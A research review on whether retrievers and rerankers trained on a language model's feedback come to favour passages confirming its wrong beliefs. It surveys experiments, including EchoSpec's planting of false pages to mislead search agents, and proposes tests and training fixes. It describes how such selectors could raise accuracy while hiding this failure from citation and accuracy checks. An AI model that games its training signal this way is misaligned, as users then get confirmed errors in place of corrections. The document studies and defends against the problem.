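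The problem would be worse if retrievers generally preferred machine-written text, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) put human-written passages and Llama 2 rewrites with the same meaning into one collection. They scored each retriever by how highly it ranked the relevant passages of each kind.

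Before training on relevance labels, the retriever Contriever favoured human text on both test collections, SciFact and Natural Questions. Another retriever, E5, strongly favoured machine text on SciFact (20.3 against 5.3) and human text on Natural Questions (33.2 against 19.7). After training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with relevance labels, both retrievers favoured machine text on both collections, although E5's preference on SciFact became smaller. Training on human text from the test domain had inconsistent effects, while training on the rewrites produced a strong preference for machine text.

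That last result is the most worrying for systems that add generated answers to their collection and then retrain the retriever on it. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve a generator's feedback. Superficial features of the text can correlate with relevance labels, so retrievers trained on those labels favour machine-written passages that share the features. Because Xion and Nejdl's rewrites kept the original meaning, their results concern a preference for writing style and don't show whether a retriever would also prefer a generator's false claims to a human correction.

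## Has self-confirmation been found in real systems?

We found no experiment that trains a retriever or reranker on a generator's feedback and then tests it for self-confirmation, though our search was limited and one may exist. The related studies we found either train a selector on correct answers or measure the generator's prior beliefs, but none does both.

### A search agent trained on correct answers

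The closest experiment concerns Search-R1, a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and answers. Its developers trained it from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the reference answer. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) compared the two models on 1,114 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It planted short pages that stated a false answer without support, and left the passage with the correct answer in the collection. For each model, it counted only the questions the model had answered correctly before the planting, and recorded how often the model switched to the planted answer.

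Search-R1 switched its answer on 48% of those questions with one planted page and on 66% with eight paraphrased copies. Both rates were four to five percentage points above Qwen's. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen themselves with the same recipe, the rate with eight copies rose from 61% to between 63% and 69%.

The difference is small, and the comparison has flaws. Qwen's prompt allowed it to abstain, which does not count as switching, while Search-R1 ran with its official prompt. The effect also seems to depend on the number of false pages. Yang and colleagues' breakdown for an agent they trained with exact-match rewards implies that the agent switched on about 35% of questions with one planted page, compared with 45% for untrained Qwen.

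With eight planted pages, the trained agent found the correct passage 31% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen. But when it missed that passage, it adopted the false answer 82% of the time, compared with 70% for Qwen. Training apparently improved the agent's search but also made it more likely to accept whatever it found.

None of this shows that the agent prefers its own beliefs. Another model invented the false answers, which were unrelated to what the agent would have said closed-book. Eight copies of a planted page cut Search-R1's average number of searches from 2.49 to about 1.9, whether the page gave the true answer or a false one. The agent tends to stop searching once a passage states an answer. That habit could protect a false belief if the first passage repeated it, but Yang and colleagues did not record the agent's closed-book answers. Search-R1 also uses the same weights to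 select passages and to answer, so its training could have changed either skill.

### Do the gains carry over to other generators?

RRPO trains a reranker on the answers of a frozen Qwen2.5-7B. If the reranker had learned to match that model's particular beliefs, it should help other generators less. Wu and colleagues tested the reranker's selections with other models, and also trained a second reranker on feedback from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows exact match on HotpotQA with the original reranker and the percentage-point gain from each trained one.

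| Generator that answers | Original reranker, % | Gain with reranker trained on 3B feedback | Gain with reranker trained on 7B feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.59 | +0.77 | +1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.24 | +1.23 | +1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.83 | +1.26 | +1.43 |

The 3B model gained slightly more from the reranker trained on the 7B model's feedback than from the one trained on its own. Wu and colleagues also report gains for Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Rewording the prompt made little difference, as the 7B model still gained 1.50 and 1.67 points with two other templates. Wu and colleagues infer that the reranker relies on "intrinsic semantic information density rather than model-specific parametric knowledge".

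The transfer is good evidence that the reranker has not mainly learned errors peculiar to one model, but much weaker evidence that it has not learned errors many models share. If Qwen and GPT-4o both wrongly answer that Tesla had malaria, a reranker that puts the malaria page first will hurt both models on that question, but their average accuracy over thousands of questions can still rise.

The average could rise even if accuracy did not improve on the questions that the generator gets wrong closed-book. Qwen2.5-7B answered 17.8% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without passages. Suppose the trained reranker raised accuracy on those questions by ten points, by keeping misleading passages away from the generator, and left accuracy on the other 82.2% unchanged. Overall accuracy would rise by 0.178 × 10 = 1.78 points, almost exactly the gain in the table.

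There is probably enough room for such an improvement. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the newer Qwen3-8B lost about 17% of its correct closed-book answers on HotpotQA when it read the top five retrieved passages. A stronger generator is likely to know most of what Qwen2.5-7B knows, so it would benefit from the same protection. Separate results for known and unknown questions would help to settle whether this happened, but Wu and colleagues do not report them.

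A shared preference for certain kinds of text could also produce the transfer. The retrievers in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* learned such a preference from relevance labels, because the passages labelled relevant tended to be easier for a language model to predict. A generator's feedback could teach a reranker a similar preference, which would also help other generators, even if they shared no beliefs with the first.

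In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), Perez and colleagues trained selectors to pick the sentences from a passage that would best convince a fixed question-answering model of a given answer, which could be any option in a multiple-choice test, including the wrong ones. The chosen sentences also made the answer more plausible to other models and to people. Persuasive evidence for a wrong answer may therefore transfer from one reader to another, just as good evidence does, which makes transfer a poor test of truth.

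### Model-specific passages and general selectors

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark seems at first to contradict RRPO's results. They gave four generators the top 20 retrieved passages for each question, one at a time. They labelled a passage useful for a generator if it turned that generator's wrong closed-book answer into a right one. Each generator then answered from its own useful passages and from those of the other three.

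These labels require the reference answer, so a working system can't produce them for new questions. In a second test, each model therefore drafted an answer from the 20 passages and then chose from the passages itself. The generators again answered from their own choices and from one another's. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Generator that answers | Kind of passages | Llama 3.1 8B's | Qwen3-8B's | Qwen3-14B's | Qwen3-32B's |
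|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Labelled useful | 76.2 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chosen by the model | 59.0 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Labelled useful | 55.0 | 74.6 | 60.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chosen by the model | 57.4 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Labelled useful | 60.9 | 66.8 | 76.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Chosen by the model | 60.8 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.3 |

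With the labelled passages, each generator does at least 10 points better on its own set than on any other generator's. When models choose the passages, it hardly matters which model chose them, since the largest difference within a row is 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing selection methods mostly capture what is useful to any model.

The labelled sets probably exaggerate how much generators differ. A passage enters a generator's set only if that generator answered correctly after reading it, so each generator's score on its own set is high by construction. A generator's set also contains no passages for questions it can answer without one. If Llama can answer such a question and Qwen3-8B can't, Qwen3-8B gets no passage for it from Llama's set and may have to answer without help. Some of Qwen3-8B's 20-point drop may therefore reflect which questions each model needs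 help with, rather than which passages it can use.

RRPO's reranker always supplies a fixed number of passages, so differences in passage count can't limit its transfer. Such a small model probably learns most easily the features that matter across many questions, such as whether a passage states an answer clearly, and these help most generators. The two studies are compatible if ideal passages differ between generators but selectors learn mainly what generators have in common, which could still include false beliefs.

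Generators also often did better with a stronger model's choices than with their own, as the 3B model did in Wu and colleagues' test. On 2WikiQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.4% with its own choices and 41.3% with those of Qwen3-32B. On HotpotQA, the figures were 41.0% and 42.7%. There are exceptions. For example, Qwen3-8B did best with its own choices on Natural Questions.

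The simplest explanation is that stronger models judge passages better, but these scores can't rule out self-confirmation. A weak model that chose passages repeating its own errors would also do better with passages chosen by another model.

#### Known and unknown questions

Separate results for known and unknown questions are more informative. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's accuracy when it read all 20 passages with its accuracy when it chose passages by judging them separately or all together. The accuracies below are in percent and include results on FEVER, a set of claims to verify.

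| What Qwen3-8B reads | 2WikiQA unknown | 2WikiQA known | HotpotQA unknown | HotpotQA known | FEVER unknown | FEVER known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 passages | 23.7 | 70.6 | 28.7 | 85.3 | 77.3 | 96.0 |
| Its choices, judged separately | 17.4 | 78.3 | 26.8 | 87.9 | 60.7 | 95.7 |
| Its choices, judged together | 28.4 | 72.8 | 30.2 | 86.2 | 78.0 | 96.0 |

When the model judged passages separately on 2WikiQA, accuracy rose by almost 8 points on known questions and fell by about 6 on unknown ones. A self-confirming selector would produce this pattern, because it would preserve right answers and leave out passages that could correct wrong ones. A selector that picks too few passages would also produce it, because a generator given little text tends to fall back on its closed-book answer.

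The second explanation seems more likely here. The prompt's requirement for new information should make agreement less likely, and the model drafted its answer after reading the passages. Judging all the passages together also improved accuracy on both kinds of 2WikiQA question. Deciding between the explanations would require checking which answers the chosen passages supported. Either way, the models chose passages by following a prompt and weren't trained on feedback, so the experiment can't show what such training would do.

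### Do agents look for support for their own wrong answers?

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used errors that the models had actually made. Their questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They recorded a model's wrong closed-book answer, then put it into a new conversation as either the model's own earlier reply or a claim by the user.

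In one experiment, the models couldn't search and received a fixed set of passages that contained the correct answer. Each model had got all of its questions wrong closed-book, so the results show how well a correction works on questions a model can't answer unaided. Even after the wrong answer had been stated confidently as their own, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss were right 93% to 95% of the time and repeated the error at most 3% of the time. A selector that found the correction for one of these generators would usually be rewarded.

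Nemotron 3 Nano was much harder to correct. It repeated the error in 27.5% of its responses, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% without the earlier answer to 57.2% with it. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron repeated it 49.1% of the time. A selector trained on feedback from such a generator would receive less reward for finding corrections.

The passages strongly affected how often the models repeated their errors. When the passages were on topic but didn't contain the correct answer, the four models together repeated their confidently stated error in 82% of the cases where they committed to an answer.

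In another experiment, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron ran their own searches on 100 questions. With the wrong answer in the conversation, the share of runs that ended in that answer rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. However, average recall of the documents containing the correct answer did not fall, going from 50.4% to 51.4% for Qwen3.5 and from 24.6% to 31.4% for Nemotron. Qwen3.5 mentioned the wrong answer in its queries more often, but the pages it found differed from those of an ordinary run no more than the pages from two ordinary runs differed from each other.

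Many of the failures look like ordinary search failures. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that repeated the error had retrieved a page with the correct answer. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that repeated it, eight had retrieved such a page but only three had opened it.

Pagadala and colleagues then placed a page with the correct answer at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a document with decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. Stating the wrong answer beforehand had no consistent effect. The rate rose from 38% to 46% for Nemotron and fell from 40% to 36% for Qwen3.5. The test covered only about 25 questions per agent, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

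Xiao and Yu found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna searched one-sidedly after a user's wrong guess, but this was not typical of the nine models they could compare. Qwen3-Next retrieved almost as much counter-evidence as before but opened it far less often. Three models, including GLM-5, mostly went wrong after opening it. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models stated their own hypothesis before searching. That comparison is closer to self-confirmation, but the facts were fictional, so the models had no real knowledge behind their hypotheses. A belief learned from thousands of web pages might influence a model's search more strongly.

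Two other studies concern beliefs in the user's question. *Retrieving Facts or Reinforcing Beliefs?* (Wan, Venditti and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoBiT, a test that uses paired scientific claims to measure confirmation bias separately in reranking and generation. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports that standard retrieval can reinforce errors when the question is biased. A self-confirming reranker, by contrast, would favour the malaria page even if the question named no disease.

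## How can self-confirmation be detected?

Accuracy is a poor detector of self-confirmation because it can rise while a selector gets worse at finding corrections. Take the generator from the earlier examples, which answers 60% of questions correctly closed-book and follows its passage 90% of the time. Suppose training raises the selector's rate of picking a correct passage from 80% to 95% on known questions, where agreement is the right choice, and lowers it from 80% to 70% on unknown ones. Accuracy then rises from 82% to 95.5% on known questions and falls from 72% to 63% on unknown ones. Overall:

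accuracy before = 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.78

accuracy after = 0.6 × 0.955 + 0.4 × 0.63 = 0.825

The share of selected passages that contain the correct answer also rises, from 80% to 85%, so an ordinary retrieval score would not reveal the problem either.

Citation checks also miss self-confirmation, because they test only whether the cited passage supports the answer, and the malaria page does support "malaria". A selector that always supplied passages agreeing with the generator's answer would pass almost every time.

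### Replacing a fact to see whether the answer changes

Counterfactual substitution tests where an answer came from. Abbas and colleagues applied it to five sizes of Qwen2.5 and to Llama 3.1 8B, using 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. The generator reads the top five retrieved passages and writes an answer with citations.
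2. A program finds a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips numbers that also appear in the question, because the question has to stay the same.
3. The program replaces the number throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default, it moves a year by 18 to 40 years.
4. The generator answers the question again from the edited passages.
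5. If the new answer gives the false number, the claim counts as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original number, the claim counts as coming from memory.

For example, when the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered "June 29, 1967". When they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

| Generator | Claims from memory, % | Memory claims with a citation, % | Passage claims with a citation, % |
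|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, these claims had citations about as often as the others, so a citation is weak evidence of where a claim came from.

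The rates depend on how far the false number is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the year was changed by two to five years and 16.3% when it was changed by 120 to 200. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smaller changes probably give the fairer estimate. Qwen2.5-14B also often reported the false number but added a warning about it. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and warned that the dates in its sources looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise that model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

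An early version of the experiment edited the text of the passages but not their titles. If the title still read "2016 Summer Olympics", a model could take the true year from it, and the program would wrongly count the answer as coming from the model's memory. Fixing this and dropping cases where the number appeared in the question lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same mistake can occur in any test that plants false facts.

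Three annotators then checked 120 of the corrected cases without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 75% to 81% of the time. Most of the mismatches were answers that followed the false passage while objecting to it, which the annotators tended to attribute to memory. The labels seem good enough to compare models, but not to judge individual cases. They also cover only claims that contain a number, and 19% to 24% of cases had no label because the new answer gave neither number.

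### Can a cheaper check replace substitution?

Substitution requires edited passages and a second answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether ten less demanding methods could identify the same claims. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random memory claim as more suspicious than a random passage claim. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The table shows four of the methods across the six models.

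| Method | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment: does any passage support the claim? | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Deletion: how much less likely is the claim without one passage? | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sentence likelihood with and without the passages | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Uncertainty at the disputed number, with and without the passages | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Entailment checking, in which a separate model judges whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance, at least partly because the entailment models were weak. The edits had removed the original number from every passage, so a careful checker should have detected that the cited passage gave a different one. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks must fail because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary passages,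 since even a perfect checker would find support for "malaria" in the unedited malaria page, but it doesn't explain the result with edited passages.

Deletion worked only slightly better. If several passages give the same date, removing one barely affects the answer, even when the generator took the date from them. If the generator also remembers the date, removing them all may not affect the answer much either. Deleting all the passages gave an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.75.

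The best methods compared the generator's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed number. Adding the passages greatly raises the generator's confidence in a number it hasn't memorized, but changes little if it has, because its confidence is already fairly high. In practice, a detector would have to search all the numbers in an answer because the disputed one wouldn't be marked. When the method had to do this, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

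Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that even the best signal measures what the generator knew rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B took 13.2% of claims from memory when it could produce the number without passages, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. Among claims the model could produce without passages, the detector's AUROC was only 0.65. At the most favourable setting on any model, only 45% of flagged claims came from memory, so false alarms outnumbered correct flags.

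All of these methods test the generator. Suppose a self-confirming selector supplies the malaria page and a tester changes "malaria" to "typhoid" on it. If the generator then answers "typhoid", it passes as faithful to its passage, even though the selector may have chosen the page because it contained "malaria". Substitution can help estimate f, the rate at which a generator follows its passages, but it can't show why the selector chose them.

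The selector needs its own tests, and the four described next are proposals. Researchers have run a version of only one, the test with matched passages, on retrievers that had not been trained on a generator's feedback.

### Does the selector choose an error over its correction?

The most direct test measures C, the share of wrong-belief questions on which the selector scores the passage that agrees with the generator's wrong answer above the one that corrects it. To find wrong-belief questions, a tester asks the generator each question several times closed-book and keeps those on which it repeats the same wrong answer. This excludes questions that the generator declines to answer or answers differently each time, because it then has no settled belief to confirm.

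The tester next looks for candidate pools that contain both a passage supporting the wrong answer and one supporting the right answer, and scores both passages with the selector before and after training. None of the questions should come from the selector's training data. The tester should measure the selector's ranking, not the generator's final answer, because Kortukov and colleagues found that a generator is more likely to keep its wrong answer when a correcting passage also happens to mention that answer. The generator's error would then look like a fault in the selector.

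If training causes self-confirmation, C should rise as training proceeds. It helps to also test a false passage that the generator doesn't agree with, such as a typhoid page when the generator believes the answer is malaria. If the selector also starts ranking the typhoid page above the true cholera passage, it may just have become worse at finding true passages.

Facts that change over time could supply suitable pools, which are hard to find. In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined old and current versions of Wikipedia pages to make pools for 3,658 questions, each asked in two ways. Every pool holds one current passage with the answer and 50 others, some of them outdated. One example is Cristiano Ronaldo's move from Juventus to Al Nassr. A generator trained before the move would probably give the outdated answer, so the pool would hold both a passage that supports its error and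 one that corrects it.

Ordinary rerankers already perform poorly on these pools. Across 19 rerankers, 84% to 98% of the passages wrongly ranked above the one with the current answer were outdated. The rest were current but didn't answer the question. This percentage depends partly on how many of the 50 passages are outdated, but the result is another reason to test the selector both before and after training.

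C can also rise for reasons other than self-confirmation. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared retrievers' scores on 250 pairs of documents for each of several features. The retrievers favoured short documents, answers near the beginning, repeated names and names spelled exactly as in the question. When a document without the answer combined these features, even the best retrievers preferred the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Training that strengthens any of these preferences could raise C. Testers could control for this by matching the passages for length, wording and the position of the answer, or by comparing C among pairs that are already similar.

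#### How many questions are enough?

Suppose C is 50% before training and 60% after. Let p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.6 and p̄ = 0.55, their average. If a tester uses different questions for the two versions of the selector, the number of wrong-belief questions each version needs is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 388

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size (its power). A generator with 60% closed-book accuracy answers 40% of questions wrong, so finding about 388 wrong-belief questions requires at least 388 / 0.4 = 970 questions for each version. If only a quarter of the pools hold both kinds of passage, the number rises to about 3,900. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% requires about four times as many questions as detecting one from 50% to 60%.

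Existing datasets are large enough in principle. Of the 2,837 Natural Questions items that Zhang and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B got about 2,140 wrong closed-book. The test would be feasible if roughly 18% of those 2,140 came with a settled wrong belief and a suitable pool. Llama 3.1 8B got only about 1,310 of 5,359 TriviaQA questions wrong, so around 30% of those 1,310 would have to qualify.

Giving both versions of the selector the same questions is more efficient. Let ψ be the share of questions on which the two versions prefer different passages, and δ the change in C. The number of wrong-belief questions is then

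n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

For example, suppose training moves the selector towards the agreeing passage on 15% of questions and towards the correcting one on 5%. Then ψ = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and n is about 155. At 60% closed-book accuracy, the tester needs only about 390 questions to find that many wrong beliefs. If the two versions' choices are unrelated, ψ is 0.5, and testing both versions on the same questions no longer reduces the number of wrong-belief questions needed per version, but the tester still needs only one set of questions instead of two.

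#### Why test the selector before training?

A selector that has never received a generator's feedback may already prefer agreeing passages. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrievers on pairs of passages that differed only in the answer. In each pair, the language model on which the retriever was built (its backbone) assigned one answer a higher probability than the other. The retrievers preferred the passage with the more likely answer in 62.5% to 94.6% of pairs. If the same were true of wrong beliefs, a C of 80% after training could mean that feedback had increased the selector's self-confirmation, reduced it or left it unchanged.

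Such a high starting point can also hide an effect, because a selector that begins at 95% can't rise by ten points, however strongly the feedback rewards agreement. Testers could measure the gap between the two passages' scores as well as which one ranks higher, because that gap can keep growing.

Comparing a selector with its earlier self isn't always enough to detect self-confirmation, because any kind of training can change its preferences. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* measured the preferences of three retrievers before and after training on ordinary relevance labels, with no generator feedback. Scores ran from −1, where only machine-written passages rank at the top, to 1, where only human-written ones do. On MS MARCO, Contriever's score fell from 0.280 to 0.012. The average size of the preference varied by only 0.003 to 0.008 between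 repeated training runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

A selector trained on the same questions with relevance labels would be a valuable extra control. If C rises from 60% to 70% with the generator's feedback and from 60% to 68% with relevance labels, the feedback itself accounts for at most a small part of the increase.

### Which answer does it prefer when the passages are otherwise identical?

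Matched passages remove most of the differences in length, style and layout. For the Tesla question, a tester could write three versions of the sentence "In 1873, Nikola Tesla contracted …", ending in "malaria", "typhoid" and "cholera". Nothing else in the text indicates which version is right, so any preference must come from what the selector has learned about the answers or the words.

If the generator believes "malaria", the most revealing comparison is between malaria and typhoid. Both answers are false, so learning the truth can't explain why a selector would prefer malaria. If self-confirmation is occurring, training should increase that preference. A growing preference for cholera, the correct answer, over both would be evidence of better factual knowledge.

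Avigad and colleagues ran the closest existing version of this test. They tested each retriever on 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". In a harder version, the likely answer appeared in a sentence that didn't answer the question, such as "Mukul Roy died in India". The table shows how often five of the retrievers preferred the sentence with the likely answer.

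| Retriever | Both sentences answer the question, % | The same, for the half of pairs where the backbone most favoured one answer, % | Only the other sentence answers the question, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5 | 68.0 | 36.6 |
| Contriever | 72.3 | 81.0 | 38.2 |
| E5-large | 91.5 | 95.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9 | 97.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6 | 99.0 | 65.0 |

The more strongly a backbone favoured one answer, the more the retriever tended to favour the passage containing it. In the harder version, Qwen3-Embedding-8B chose the sentence that didn't answer the question almost two times in three. The rate of such errors varied greatly with the type of fact, from 0% to 100% for some retrievers, so it depends partly on how close the two sentences were in meaning.

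The likely answer in these pairs was generally also the correct one, and favoring correct answers isn't an error in a retriever. Avigad and colleagues therefore also used questions with several valid answers. All the retrievers tended to rank passages with an answer their backbone had learned above passages with equally valid answers it hadn't learned, so correctness alone can't explain the preference.

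This makes shared pretraining a more plausible route to self-confirmation. But Avigad and colleagues measured the beliefs of each retriever's own backbone, and they didn't select pairs in which the believed answer was false. A test for self-confirmation would need to measure the beliefs of a separate generator, select pairs in which its believed answer is false, and use a selector trained on feedback.

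Sentences that differ only in the answer can still produce false alarms, because training might strengthen a general preference for common words, and "malaria" may be more common than "typhoid". The tester can balance this by making each answer the generator's belief in some questions and the alternative in others. Short template sentences are also unlike real documents. A more realistic test would edit a real passage before the selector scores it, changing the title as well as the text to avoid the mistake that inflated Abbas and colleagues' early results.

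### Do the selections help a generator with different beliefs?

Another approach is to give the selected passages to a second generator that wasn't used in training. If the selector has learned to confirm errors specific to the first generator, its advantage over the untrained selector should shrink or reverse when the second generator answers. The comparison should focus on questions that the first generator gets wrong and the second answers differently when neither is given passages, because an average over all questions can hide the effect. RRPO's gains carried over to other generators, but those results are averages over all questions.

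For a co-trained system, the second reader could be a model trained on randomly chosen passages, as EVAL-X is for classifiers. This would help expose a private code, but not one-sided evidence.

Accuracy can fall with the new generator for reasons other than self-confirmation. Zhang and colleagues found that passages useful to one generator often helped another less, even without a trained selector. The tester should therefore check which answers the selected passages support, as well as the accuracy scores.

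Testing a selector's passages on a second generator can miss self-confirmation if the two generators share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Open-ended questions allow many more wrong answers, so the overlap may be smaller.

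Choosing a model from another family is not a reliable solution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal states. But shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another method they rose slightly. The formula helps to explain why. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both would accept the same 4% even if their errors were unrelated, and lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the total only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Shared errors in individual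 pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it is better to measure them for each pair than to infer them from the models' families.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable measure:

overlap = (cases where both models give the same wrong answer) / (cases where at least one model is wrong)

A tester could ask several candidate generators the same questions closed-book and choose two that rarely give the same wrong answer. Both must still be wrong, in different ways, on enough questions to test whether a selector favours one error over another. A second generator that answered every question correctly would share no errors with the first, but it couldn't be used for this test.

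### Do two selectors lean towards their own generators' errors?

The strongest of the four tests is to train two copies of the same selector, one on feedback from generator A and the other on feedback from generator B, with the same starting weights, questions and candidate pools. Both selectors then score passages for new questions that the generators answer wrongly, and differently, without passages. For example, if generator A answers that Tesla had malaria and generator B answers that he had typhoid, both selectors score the malaria and typhoid passages.

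Let s_A and s_B be the scores from the two selectors, expressed on a common scale. For each question, the lean is

lean = [s_A(malaria) − s_A(typhoid)] − [s_B(malaria) − s_B(typhoid)]

A positive average means each selector favours its own generator's errors more than the other selector does. For example, if selector A scores malaria at 0.7 and typhoid at 0.5, while selector B scores them at 0.6 and 0.55, the lean is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Both selectors score the malaria page higher, perhaps because it is shorter, but the subtraction removes the part of the gap they share.

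*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside retrieval. Language models acting as judges favoured student models related to them, and the bias was stronger when the student was smaller. This makes the design promising, but it is little evidence of how large the effect would be in a selector, whose reward depends on correct answers rather than a judge's preferences.

Generators can differ in more than their beliefs. If generator A handles lists well and generator B handles full sentences better, each selector may learn to favor its generator's format. If the malaria pages happened to be lists, the lean would then be a false alarm. Using matched passages in the final test prevents this. The test would improve further if the generators were two copies of one model, fine-tuned to hold different false beliefs about a set of invented facts. The copies would then process passages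 in nearly the same way, so any lean would be much easier to attribute to their beliefs. Each copy would still have to follow corrections after fine-tuning, or neither selector would be rewarded for finding them.

Two selectors trained with the same generator can end up with different preferences if their training samples different passages, and testing more questions doesn't reduce this chance variation. A tester should therefore train several selectors with each generator and check that their preferences differ more between generators than between runs with the same generator. This test therefore needs the most compute of the four.

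The test also can't detect errors that both generators share, because the subtraction removes any preference the two selectors share. A lean of zero would therefore rule out only self-confirmation specific to one generator, and models often share wrong answers. To look for the shared kind, the tester has to return to C, using questions that both generators get wrong in the same way, and compare selectors trained on feedback with one trained on relevance labels.

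## Which training changes reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

In the simple reward model, a selector learns to avoid contradicting its generator when it trains on questions the generator already answers correctly, because a distractor can turn those answers wrong. A developer can drop such questions, change how the reward treats them, or add better corrections to the candidate pool. Researchers have tried versions of all three, mostly to raise accuracy, but in the experiments below they did not measure whether the selector came to favour passages that agree with the generator. The case for each change therefore rests largely on reasoning about how it works.

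### Dropping questions that a plain search already answers

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, train a search agent and leave the generator frozen. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, writes queries, keeps up to three documents from each search and decides when to stop. Qwen2.5-14B then answers from the documents the agent kept. The reward, called Gain Beyond RAG, compares that answer with the one the generator gives after a plain search for the original question:

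gain = Acc(G(q, D_agent), a) − Acc(G(q, D_plain), a)

Subtracting the second term does not by itself change which documents the agent learns to favour, for the same reason that subtracting the closed-book score doesn't. Filtering the training questions matters more. Jiang and colleagues train only on questions where the second term is zero because the plain search led to a wrong answer. This cut the training set from 169,615 questions to 70,286, and training needed only about 2,400 of them.

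With Qwen2.5-14B as the generator, accuracy over six question sets averaged 57.6% with the agent's documents and 50.6% with the plain search. Claude 3 Haiku, which took no part in training, scored 58.9% with the agent's documents and 51.1% with the plain search. On five medical question sets, where the agent searched Wikipedia, PubMed and textbooks, Haiku's average rose from 74.6% to 76.6%. Training took 114 minutes, compared with 3,780 for Search-R1. Jiang and colleagues report no run without the filter, so the filter's share of the gain is unknown.

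The filter is designed to concentrate training on hard questions, but it tests whether the generator fails after a plain search, not whether it fails closed-book. It therefore keeps every question that the generator could answer closed-book but got wrong after the search because a distractor misled it. On those questions, a selector that favors passages supporting the closed-book answer still earns full reward.

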